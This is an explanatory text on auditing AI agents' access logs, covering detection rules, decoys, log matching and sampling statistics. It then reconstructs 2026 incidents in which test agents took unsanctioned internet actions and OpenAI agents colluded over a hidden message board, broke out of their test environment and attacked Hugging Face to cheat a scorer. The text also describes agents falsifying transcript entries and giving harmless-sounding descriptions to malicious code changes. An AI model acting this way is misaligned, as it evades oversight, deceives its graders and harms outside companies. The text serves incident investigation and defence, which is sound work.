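Ordinary faults may be a more common reason to run these checks than theft. Many companies host Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a model with published weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite Moonshot's 2025 comparison of these hosts, in which some reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version on rough measures of how the model called tools. The comparison doesn't establish why the hosts differed. A shop that moved its refund agent from one host to another could have found it calling different tools, even though the transcript showed the same model name. Because the weights are public, a customer could have tested a host with Token-DiFR at temperature zero or with model equality testing.

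In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse. Karvonen and colleagues describe one bug that systematically stopped the server from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. They say its symptoms included Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code.

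Activation fingerprints would probably have missed a fault like this, because the model's calculations can be correct while the sampling software picks the wrong token. Token-DiFR also checks sampling. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a milder bug, in which the sampler ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the 2 or 32 most likely ones. Token-DiFR detected both versions in an 8-billion-parameter model. In the 30-billion-parameter model on mixed hardware, averaging the gaps failed to reveal the milder version, so the checker again had to give more weight to rare large gaps. Only Anthropic could have run such a replay, because Claude's weights are secret. Customers could have compared new answers with any old ones they had saved.

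### Changes that leave the outputs alone

A replay can reveal a changed system prompt only if it starts from the approved one. When somebody altered Grok's system prompt in May 2025, the model itself could have been working as before. If so, a replay using the altered prompt from the server's log would have matched every token. The shop should therefore take the system prompt from its signed manifest and use the log only for the customer's messages and the tool results.

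Random selection can miss a change that rarely takes effect. Suppose an altered model behaves normally except for five refunds a month, and the shop replays 1% of responses. The shop's chance of selecting at least one of the five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. It makes sense to replay every response that leads to a large refund and a random sample of the rest.

Other changes don't affect the outputs. An administrator could set the model server to send a copy of every prompt, with the customers' addresses, to a machine outside the company. The model would receive the same input and produce the same tokens, so a replay would find no unusual gap, the fingerprints would match, and a zero-knowledge proof would pass. These checks would also miss somebody copying the access log or giving the runtime a second network route to the orders database. Attestation could reveal the first change if the copying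 code is part of the measured software. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from network and host records, where the copy would appear as a connection to an unfamiliar address.

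## Finding suspicious accesses and testing the trail for gaps

A supervisor has to search millions of ordinary log entries for suspicious accesses, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address, and check that the trail records every access. Software can do most of the searching, but it raises false alarms, and the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare misuse is.

### The base-rate problem

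Suppose a trail holds 13 million events, about as many as Elastic collected from its coding agents in two months, and 130 of them are unauthorised. A detector catches 99% of the unauthorised events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

130 × 0.99 ≈ 129 true alarms

12,999,870 × 0.001 ≈ 13,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm would need almost 1,100 hours to review them all. Lowering the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 11,700 false alarms, while catching every unauthorised event would add one true alarm.

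Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated what share of alarms would be real on a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector flags all twenty of those records and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson expected people to ignore a system long before the share fell that low. He based this on studies of power stations and factories, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

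Real workloads look much like his example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still names the base rate as a primary cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts face so many false alarms that they miss real ones.

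### Counting alarms by run

Grouping events by run can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the 13 million events come from 130,000 runs of 100 events each, and 13 runs contain ten unauthorised events each. The analyst opens a run only if the detector has flagged a minimum number of its events.

| Flagged events needed | Ordinary runs she opens | Bad runs she opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 12,400 | 13 of 13 |
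| 2 | About 600 | 13 of 13 |
| 3 | About 20 | 13 of 13 |

Grouping flags by run hardly helps by itself, since most false alarms fall in different runs. Requiring several flags in the same run improves the results. With a minimum of three, 13 of the roughly 33 runs she opens are bad.

These figures assume that false alarms are spread randomly across runs. In practice, one unusual but legitimate task can set off a dozen alarms in the same run, so the analyst would open more than 20 ordinary runs. She would also miss almost every run with a single unauthorised access. Some events, such as the refund agent reading the staff table, should therefore trigger a review on their own.

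Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested several ways to rank an alert by the other alerts around it. They measured how often a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one in eight sets of alerts. Ranking by the severity that each rule's author had assigned scored 0.72 on average, where 0.5 is chance. Counting how many different rules had fired on the same machine or network address within an hour scored 0.87, and a weighted combination of five signals scored 0.92.

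One set contained 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. The combination put 43 of the 44 true alerts in the top tenth of the list, while ranking by severity put about 29 there. An analyst who read the combination's top tenth would still see about 20 false alerts for each true one.

The refund agent's machine may host forty runs at once, so the shop would have to group alerts by run number, which Uetz and colleagues didn't test. Seven of their eight sets came from test networks with simulated users. The best version of the ranking uses alerts from both before and after an event, so with a one-hour window the analyst waits half an hour for a final rank. Alerts from an intruder who leaves long gaps between steps would rank lower, although a single step often sets off several rules at once.

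### Fixed rules and their exceptions

A fixed rule describes in advance which accesses should raise an alarm. The refund agent has a narrow job, so a few rules cover much of what could go wrong:

- The agent connects to a server that is not on its approved list.
- The agent reads a table that has nothing to do with orders.
- A run for one customer reads another customer's order.
- The agent makes a refund above €50 and the trail has no approval for it.

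An analyst can see why such a rule fired, but Axelsson notes that fixed rules have difficulty detecting new kinds of intrusion.

A coding agent's rules are harder to write because it needs broader permissions and starts programs, reads files and installs packages all day. Elastic advises operators not to respond by exempting everything the agent's process does. It recommends rules for a few outcomes, such as collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination, and says to keep them on even for approved agents. Elastic sells such rules, but its reasoning is sound, because a blanket exemption would also cover misuse of the agent.

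Exceptions to detection rules tend to accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of these rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in place three years later. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exception when the rule was the only one in the collection for a particular technique. The counts are approximate because they come from a program that agreed fairly well, but not perfectly, with hand labels. They also cover only public rules, and companies may manage their private rules differently.

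Suppose a nightly stock report reads 900 orders and sets off an alarm. An exception for the report's own workload identity would be safer than one for any program called `stock-report`, because a program's name is weak evidence of what it is. Of the SigmaHQ exceptions that rely on a file path, 64.1% would apply to any program with a suitable filename. Giving the exception an expiry date would also make it safer, because somebody would have to review it.

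### Learned baselines

Software can also learn what an agent normally does and flag departures from it. If the refund agent usually reads between one and three orders per run, a run that reads 900 stands out even if nobody wrote a rule limiting the number. Axelsson says this approach could catch new kinds of attack and the misuse of legitimate permissions, but warns that an attacker can gradually teach the system to treat misuse as normal. To limit this, the shop can keep a baseline from a month it has carefully reviewed and compare new runs with both that baseline and last week's runs.

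A new model version can suddenly change an agent's access pattern. After an update, the refund agent might start checking the returns policy twice in every run, and each run would look unusual compared with the old baseline. The shop can build a baseline for the new version on test cases before it goes live, though test customers won't behave quite like real ones.

Rarity alone is also weak evidence that an alert is true. When Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts only by how rare their type was, true alerts ranked above false ones 48% of the time on average, no better than chance, though results varied widely between the eight sets. Most of the sets were too short to test rarity over a week or more, so ranking against a longer history might work better.

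### Decoy credentials

A *decoy credential* is a password or key that looks real but has no legitimate use. The shop could leave a login called `orders_backup` in a settings file on the runtime's machine and set the database to refuse it and raise an alarm. No refund requires that login, so almost any attempt to use it deserves an investigation. A decoy largely avoids the base-rate problem because the 13 million ordinary events should not involve it. The shop's own security scanner might try every key it finds, so the shop should exempt the scanner or expect false alarms from it.

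The database should raise the alarm, because the agent can't suppress it there. Trying to log in with the decoy is stronger evidence than reading the settings file that contains it, since agents often read whole folders to find one setting. A decoy doesn't detect an agent that misuses its own valid credential. If the refund agent reads 900 orders with the login that the credential store gave it, it never uses the decoy login, `orders_backup`, so no alarm goes off.

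### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a whole run and compare it with the agent's instructions. It might flag a run in which the customer asked about one parcel and the agent read four other people's orders, even if each query was allowed on its own.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, uses such reviewers to look for cheating in its evaluations. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it gives a transcript to three models. Each model also receives the task's original score, its intended solution and a *rubric*, a written guide that lists known kinds of cheating with examples of what does and doesn't count. The models return a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, which let a person go straight to the suspicious step without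 reading the whole transcript. CAISI counted a case as detected if the average confidence was at least 5.

CAISI's description gives no error rates. In Dai and colleagues' experiments on spotting falsified entries, the best model wrongly flagged 5% of genuine records. At that rate, a model reviewing 130,000 runs would raise about 6,500 false alarms. Model review would therefore work better on runs that another method has already flagged, similar to how Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts in July 2026.

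Hidden instructions in a carrier's reply could also mislead the reviewer. The reviewer should therefore have no tools, and its verdict alone should never close a case that a fixed rule opened.

| Method | What it could catch in the shop | Common false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A read of another customer's order | A legitimate task that nobody listed | Misuse that nobody foresaw, or that an exception covers |
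| Learned baseline | A run that reads 900 orders | The first week after a model update | Slow changes, and misuse that looks ordinary |
| Decoy credential | An attempt to log in as `orders_backup` | The shop's own security scanner | Misuse of a valid credential |
| Language model | Reads that have nothing to do with the customer's message | An odd but reasonable step | Anything missing from the record it reads |

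### The argument for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that people who test agents should check how an agent reached its result as well as whether it passed. Most agent benchmarks report only a pass rate. An agent can pass by finding the answer online or exploiting a fault in the scoring program, and it can fail because a tool was broken. It can also do harm while reaching a correct result. For example, the refund agent might correctly refund €60 after reading 900 orders it didn't need.

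Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves simulated airline customers, queries a database and follows a policy. They studied 13 models. First they looked for tasks that almost every model failed, particularly those where stronger models did relatively worse. They then had two language models judge whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct, and checked each question by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

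- In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy.
- In eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models had therefore completed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from the manual checks.

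The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for such reviews, which apply equally well to an access trail:

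1. Decide what the review is for. When searching for rare, dangerous actions, avoid missing any, since a person can check the few that turn up.
2. Make sure the record includes everything the reviewer needs, such as the agent's full instructions.
3. Write a rubric, and compare its results with human judgements on records that played no part in writing it.
4. Measure how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs before claiming that it affects the outcome.

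The first principle works only if the search raises few false alarms. If it produces 13,000, a person can no longer check them all.

Kirgis and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that better benchmarks would not make log reading unnecessary, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Results alone are not enough either, because a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a shortcut predicts this poorly. The hardest objection is that language models do most of the reading, so somebody has to evaluate them too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished record is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That seems right for obvious actions, such as deleting a database, but less convincing for subtle ones, and their third principle exists because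 reviewers do make mistakes.

The paper is about test transcripts, which usually come from the runtime, so a supervisor who reads an access trail this way still needs records from outside the runtime.

### A review of 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to carry out such a review in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the model companies' filters against cyberattacks. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

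AISI staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes of the alert and found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour. Over the following days, AISI scanned all the transcripts automatically and had experts read them. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

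The network alert led AISI to one run, and the wider review brought the total to ten. The alert was also late, as the activity had begun on 25 July. It came from general security monitoring because AISI had not set up any monitoring of the evaluation while it ran. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

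The high base rate helped the reviewers here. About 8% of the runs contained an unsanctioned action, so even a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of the other runs would have produced only five or six false alarms. A company with 130,000 ordinary runs could not read its transcripts as thoroughly. Searching transcripts also can't find actions they don't record, so 19 is best read as a minimum.

### Matching three logs

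An auditor can look for missing accesses by comparing records of the same events from different components. For the refund agent's queries to the orders database, she can compare the logs from the tool gateway, the network and the database.

| Gateway | Network | Database | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An ordinary query |
| Yes | No | No | A policy check blocked the call, or the tool used a stored answer |
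| Yes | Yes | No | The database refused the query, or its logging failed |
| No | Yes | Yes | A program went around the gateway, or the gateway's logging failed |
| No | No | Yes | Somebody used the login from a place that the network log doesn't cover |
| No | Yes | No | A program connected but sent no query, or two logs failed |

The best way to match database entries to tool calls is by the run number in each query's comment. Matching by time alone can hide gaps. If the database receives three queries a second and the auditor accepts any entry within two seconds of a tool call, about 12 entries will qualify for each call, so the auditor could easily match a query that bypassed the gateway to somebody else's tool call.

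Entries in the gateway, database and network logs don't correspond one to one, because a single tool call may send several queries and a pooled connection may carry hundreds. The auditor should therefore match queries to tool calls, and use the network log to check which machine each connection came from. The most urgent unmatched entries are database queries with no tool call, because either somebody read data without going through the gateway or the gateway failed to record the call.

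### Planted test accesses

Matching finds an access only if at least one log contains it. To test for accesses that every log misses, a tester can make some herself, keep a private list of them, and check later whether each one appears in the trail. In the shop, she could create a fake customer with a fake order and send the refund agent ordinary-looking messages about it. The team that runs the trail shouldn't know which orders are tests.

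If a share *p* of all accesses goes unrecorded, the chance that the trail still contains all *n* test accesses is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of accesses go unrecorded, the probability that all 299 test accesses appear in the trail is 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, just under 5%. If all 299 do appear, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accesses go unrecorded. To lower that limit to 0.1%, she would need 2,995 tests without a miss. If one of the 299 is missing, she can claim with the same confidence only that fewer than about 1.6% go unrecorded, and she should also find out why that access wasn't recorded.

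This calculation treats the tests as a random sample of all accesses. If the tester runs them only on weekday mornings, the result doesn't cover a nightly job that runs while the logging disk is full. If the agent can reach data through the orders database, the document search and the carrier, she needs 299 tests on each route to support the 1% claim for each. The tests should also include calls that fail or that a policy check blocks.

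The trail's entry for each test has to be correct as well as present. The tester knows the customer, order and time of each test, so she can check them against the entry. This would reveal a connection pool that puts one run's number on another run's query.

### Estimating what both logs missed

Biologists use *capture-recapture* to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of a later catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish.

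Two logs can play the part of the two catches. Suppose that for one month's queries to the orders database, the gateway log has 9,500 entries, the database log has 9,800, and 9,310 appear in both. The gateway therefore recorded 9,310 ÷ 9,800 = 95% of the queries that the database recorded. If it recorded 95% of all the others too, the total is:

9,500 × 9,800 ÷ 9,310 = 10,000 queries

The two logs together contain 9,500 + 9,800 − 9,310 = 9,990 different queries, so about 10 are in neither. Chance variation alone gives a likely range of about 4 to 16.

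The auditor should spend more of her time on the 680 queries that appear in only one log, because she can examine them. Of these, 490 are missing from the gateway log and 190 from the database log. Another 10 queries may be missing from both logs, so she can't look them up.

The method assumes that the logs fail independently. Suppose both send their entries to the same storage server, which stops for ten minutes while the agent makes 400 queries. Neither log contains those queries, so the estimate is still 10,000 when the true total is 10,400. A gap in each recorder's heartbeats would reveal the outage. The pairing must also be accurate, because false pairs lower the estimate and missed pairs raise it.

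### When somebody avoids the logs

Both statistics describe accidental gaps. They fail when an actor deliberately avoids the logs.

Planted accesses only show how well the trail records the routes that the tester used. Even 299 successes don't show whether the trail would record an agent that reached the data by another route. The capture-recapture estimate has a similar limit. If an agent read 1,000 orders through a connection that neither the gateway nor the database logs, the counts would still be 9,500, 9,800 and 9,310, and the estimate would still be 10,000. More tests of the same routes or more months of data from the same logs wouldn't reveal these accesses.

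The auditor needs other evidence against such an actor. She can check whether other routes exist, for example by trying to connect to the database directly from the agent's container. She can also compare the trail with totals kept for other purposes. PostgreSQL counts the rows that queries read from each table, the cloud company's bill includes the volume of outgoing data, and the payment company reports the month's refunds. If the database counted far more rows than the logged queries could have read, some queries are probably missing from the trail. A database administrator can reset PostgreSQL's counters, so the shop should regularly copy them to a machine that those administrators don't control.

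### An audit of the refund agent

An auditor who wants to check the refund agent's accesses for September could proceed as follows:

1. List every server and database that the agent could have reached, according to the network rules and its permissions. Mark which logs the agent, its developers and the shop's administrators could have changed.
2. Collect each log from whoever keeps it. The payment records should come from the payment company, not from the team that runs the agent.
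3. Check the hash chains and signatures, and compare the latest hashes with the copies that outside witnesses hold. Look for missing sequence numbers and heartbeats.
4. Confirm from the attestation reports and signed manifests which versions of the gateway, model and system prompt were running, and note the date of each change.
5. Match the gateway, network and database records by run number. Find an explanation for each leftover entry, starting with queries that have no tool call.
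6. Open the tester's private list and look for each planted access. Work out the result separately for each route.
7. Estimate how many queries both logs missed, and compare the logged totals with the row counts, the data volumes and the payment company's report.
8. Have a tester try to reach the orders database from the agent's container without using the gateway. The network should refuse the connection, and a log should contain the refusal.
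9. Run the fixed rules and the baseline over the joined records, grouped by run, and check for any use of the decoy login. Read every run that these methods flag, with a language model's notes as a guide.
10. Read a random sample of the runs that nothing flagged. If 299 contain no misuse, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs do. With 130,000 runs, that still allows for almost 1,300 bad ones, so this step can reveal a common problem but not a rare one.
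11. Give a verdict for each rule, and say which records it depends on.

The payment company's report might list 212 refunds above €50, while the shop has approvals for 209. If the approval list is complete, the agent made three refunds without the required approval. If the approval system was down for an hour that month and all three refunds fall within that hour, the auditor can't tell from the trail whether they were approved and would have to ask the supervisors who were on duty.

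## Reconstructing what AI agents accessed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face had records of an intruder it couldn't identify, while OpenAI had the intruder's transcripts but didn't yet know that they described a break-in at another company.

The intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents, which the company was testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking so that the results would show the models' full ability. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, the package server, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on the tasks.

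### Signals from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before it connected its agents to the intrusion.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board on Artifactory, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a program scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
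| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and monitoring raised an alert | Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests from accounts linked to Artifactory | OpenAI traced them to an ExploitGym test and began stopping the tests |
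| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared their evidence |

On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But when OpenAI rebuilt the server a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board running the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

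OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the rebuilt server started empty, without the earlier messages. The outside investigators who later studied the case saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Most of what the public knows about May and June therefore comes from OpenAI's account.

When Hugging Face made its disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI held hundreds of recent test transcripts in which agents discussed attacking that company. A text search for "Hugging Face" would probably have found them. Many harmless transcripts would have matched too, because agents often look for models and datasets there, but limiting the search to that month's hacking tests would have kept the results manageable.

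The alert on 19 July came from a different attack, in which agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this attack didn't contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, but without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover that intrusion.

### The three matches

While investigating the July alert, OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had shown that an intruder had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

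Hugging Face then reported two more matches. Its evidence contained the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1.

Together, the three matches made coincidence unlikely, but each was weaker by itself. The agents had also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them, so different intruders could have used the same credential. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, but OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its server name could have appeared in the logs for ordinary reasons. The storage account was more specific, because both investigations had identified it as part of an attack.

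None of them required synchronised clocks or a shared trace identifier, which two unconnected companies would rarely have. An operator that removes credentials from its logs can still allow such a comparison by keeping a hash of each one, so that two companies can compare hashes without sending each other working keys.

### Hugging Face's 17,600 actions

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion by correlating several security alerts. It needed a much more detailed record to find out what the intruder had done.

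Hugging Face reconstructed what AI agents did in its systems in July 2026 partly from the agents' own logs. The agents ran the whole attack from a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running code, which they had taken over after a customer of the cloud company Modal left it open to the internet. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), its staff retrieved some of these logs from the sandbox while stopping the intrusion. They matched the entries to commands, and then to Hugging Face's own logs from the machines that process datasets. This gave them about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

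noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up the outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's container clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
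| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The agents had administrator rights in the sandbox, so they could have changed or deleted these logs. Hugging Face's own logs support the entries for actions that reached its systems, but actions that took place only inside the sandbox may have no second record. The company also recovered only some of the logs, so 17,600 is a minimum.

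Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so their number is a poor measure of how much the agents accessed. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. OpenAI also reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

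Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider. The model helped to build a timeline, list the affected credentials, decode most of the encrypted material and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. It recommends that other companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

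The evidence couldn't settle some questions. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real *rootkits*, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Replacing a machine may be the only safe choice when an investigator can't establish whether it is clean.

Hugging Face's records also made it hard to tell which agents were attacking. Hundreds took part, but the summary refers to a single agent because the attack came through one sandbox. Connecting the attack's actions to separate agents required OpenAI's records.

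### METR and Redwood's investigation

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study those records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

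The researchers had two main sources. One was a copy of the Artifactory storage area that the agents had used as their main message board. It contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the agents' usual marker for a message. Many of these were fragments of larger files, and after joining them the researchers counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

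The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The researchers could follow an idea from one agent to another by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They could also see which agents started the attack and which joined later.

Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. From the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, a language model detected an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It classed the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate, so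 the evidence for their conclusion is moderate.

Even the transcripts left some events unexplained. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. The researchers suspect some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one.

### Estimating when each action took place

OpenAI's transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't restore the timestamps within the available time and computing budget. The researchers therefore looked for places where an agent had seen the time, such as in a web server's reply, and estimated when the actions in between took place.

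Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 11:00 at step 260. Step 230 is halfway between those steps, so its estimated time is 10:30. But if step 210 was a download that took 50 minutes, the real time would be about 10:55. The method works best when the known times are close together.

OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls, which the researchers used to check their method. The researchers' times for major events also agreed well with those in OpenAI's report.

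| Event | Wijk and colleagues (UTC) | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face machine first returns internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face machine | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

This agreement is only partly independent, because the researchers relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details. The accounts also differ on the first event. The researchers describe two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. The agent may have found two first and the others soon afterwards, but neither report explains the difference.

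### Testing the transcripts for gaps

OpenAI chose the first transcripts it gave the researchers. By the second visit there were about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

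OpenAI then used a simpler and broader search. For two models, it supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. The researchers drew another 100 messages from the board:

- For 93, they found both the agent and the exact step that produced the message.
- For six, they found the likely agent but not the step.
- For one, they found neither.

The investigators concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone, with one failure in 100, supports a slightly weaker claim: with 95% confidence, the true share is above about 95%. The transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity itself, because some end early and others lost a section when an agent's container reset.

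The test measures coverage of one message board, so its result would be the same no matter how many agents attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The 285 transcripts from the earlier search could include some of these agents, but the researchers could not estimate how many were missing. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and other parts of Artifactory, though the researchers believe these channels carried only a small share of the messages.

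The copy of the board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of much of the surrounding infrastructure. In the earlier transcripts, the researchers found several failed attempts to edit or delete messages. They consider later changes unlikely, but had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

### Using one of the models to investigate itself

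Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers could read only a small part themselves. They gave most of the work to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of computing credit.

The agents used for the analysis made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. A third described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious or that its accompanying description was false. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could.

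GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the intrusion. About 5% of the agents involved used it, and the rest used an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but say they might have missed some. Hugging Face's analysis didn't have this problem, because it used GLM-5.2, which came from another developer. In a future investigation, it makes sense to repeat at least the most important searches with a model that played no part in the incident.

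### False entries in the transcripts

The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended. Many therefore looked for ways to alter the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. One transcript contains a command that should have displayed "REAL", followed by the result "SPOOFTEST".

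All the cases of falsification the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. Their search missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the real share is probably higher. More careful falsification would also be harder to detect. They found no case in which an agent had successfully removed an earlier entry. Agents did edit log files inside their own containers, but a separate mechanism produced the transcripts the researchers read.

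OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues say that agents altered results in the actual transcripts the team examined.

Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts the researchers read. But the researchers think a model checking ExploitGym transcripts for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript they did, although OpenAI had not set up such a model. If OpenAI's monitors also read those transcripts, OpenAI's statement is wrong for the 96 cases. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August, and neither report resolves the conflict. OpenAI could settle it by publishing one of the falsified tool calls as it appears in the transcript and in the monitors' log.

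An outside record of the commands the machine actually ran could have exposed these false results, but a hash chain would not have, because the results were already false when they reached the transcript.

Both reports found many attempts by the agents to fool automatic graders and little sign of plans to mislead people at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did find agents that gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes at Hugging Face, where people might have read the descriptions.

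### The terms of the investigation

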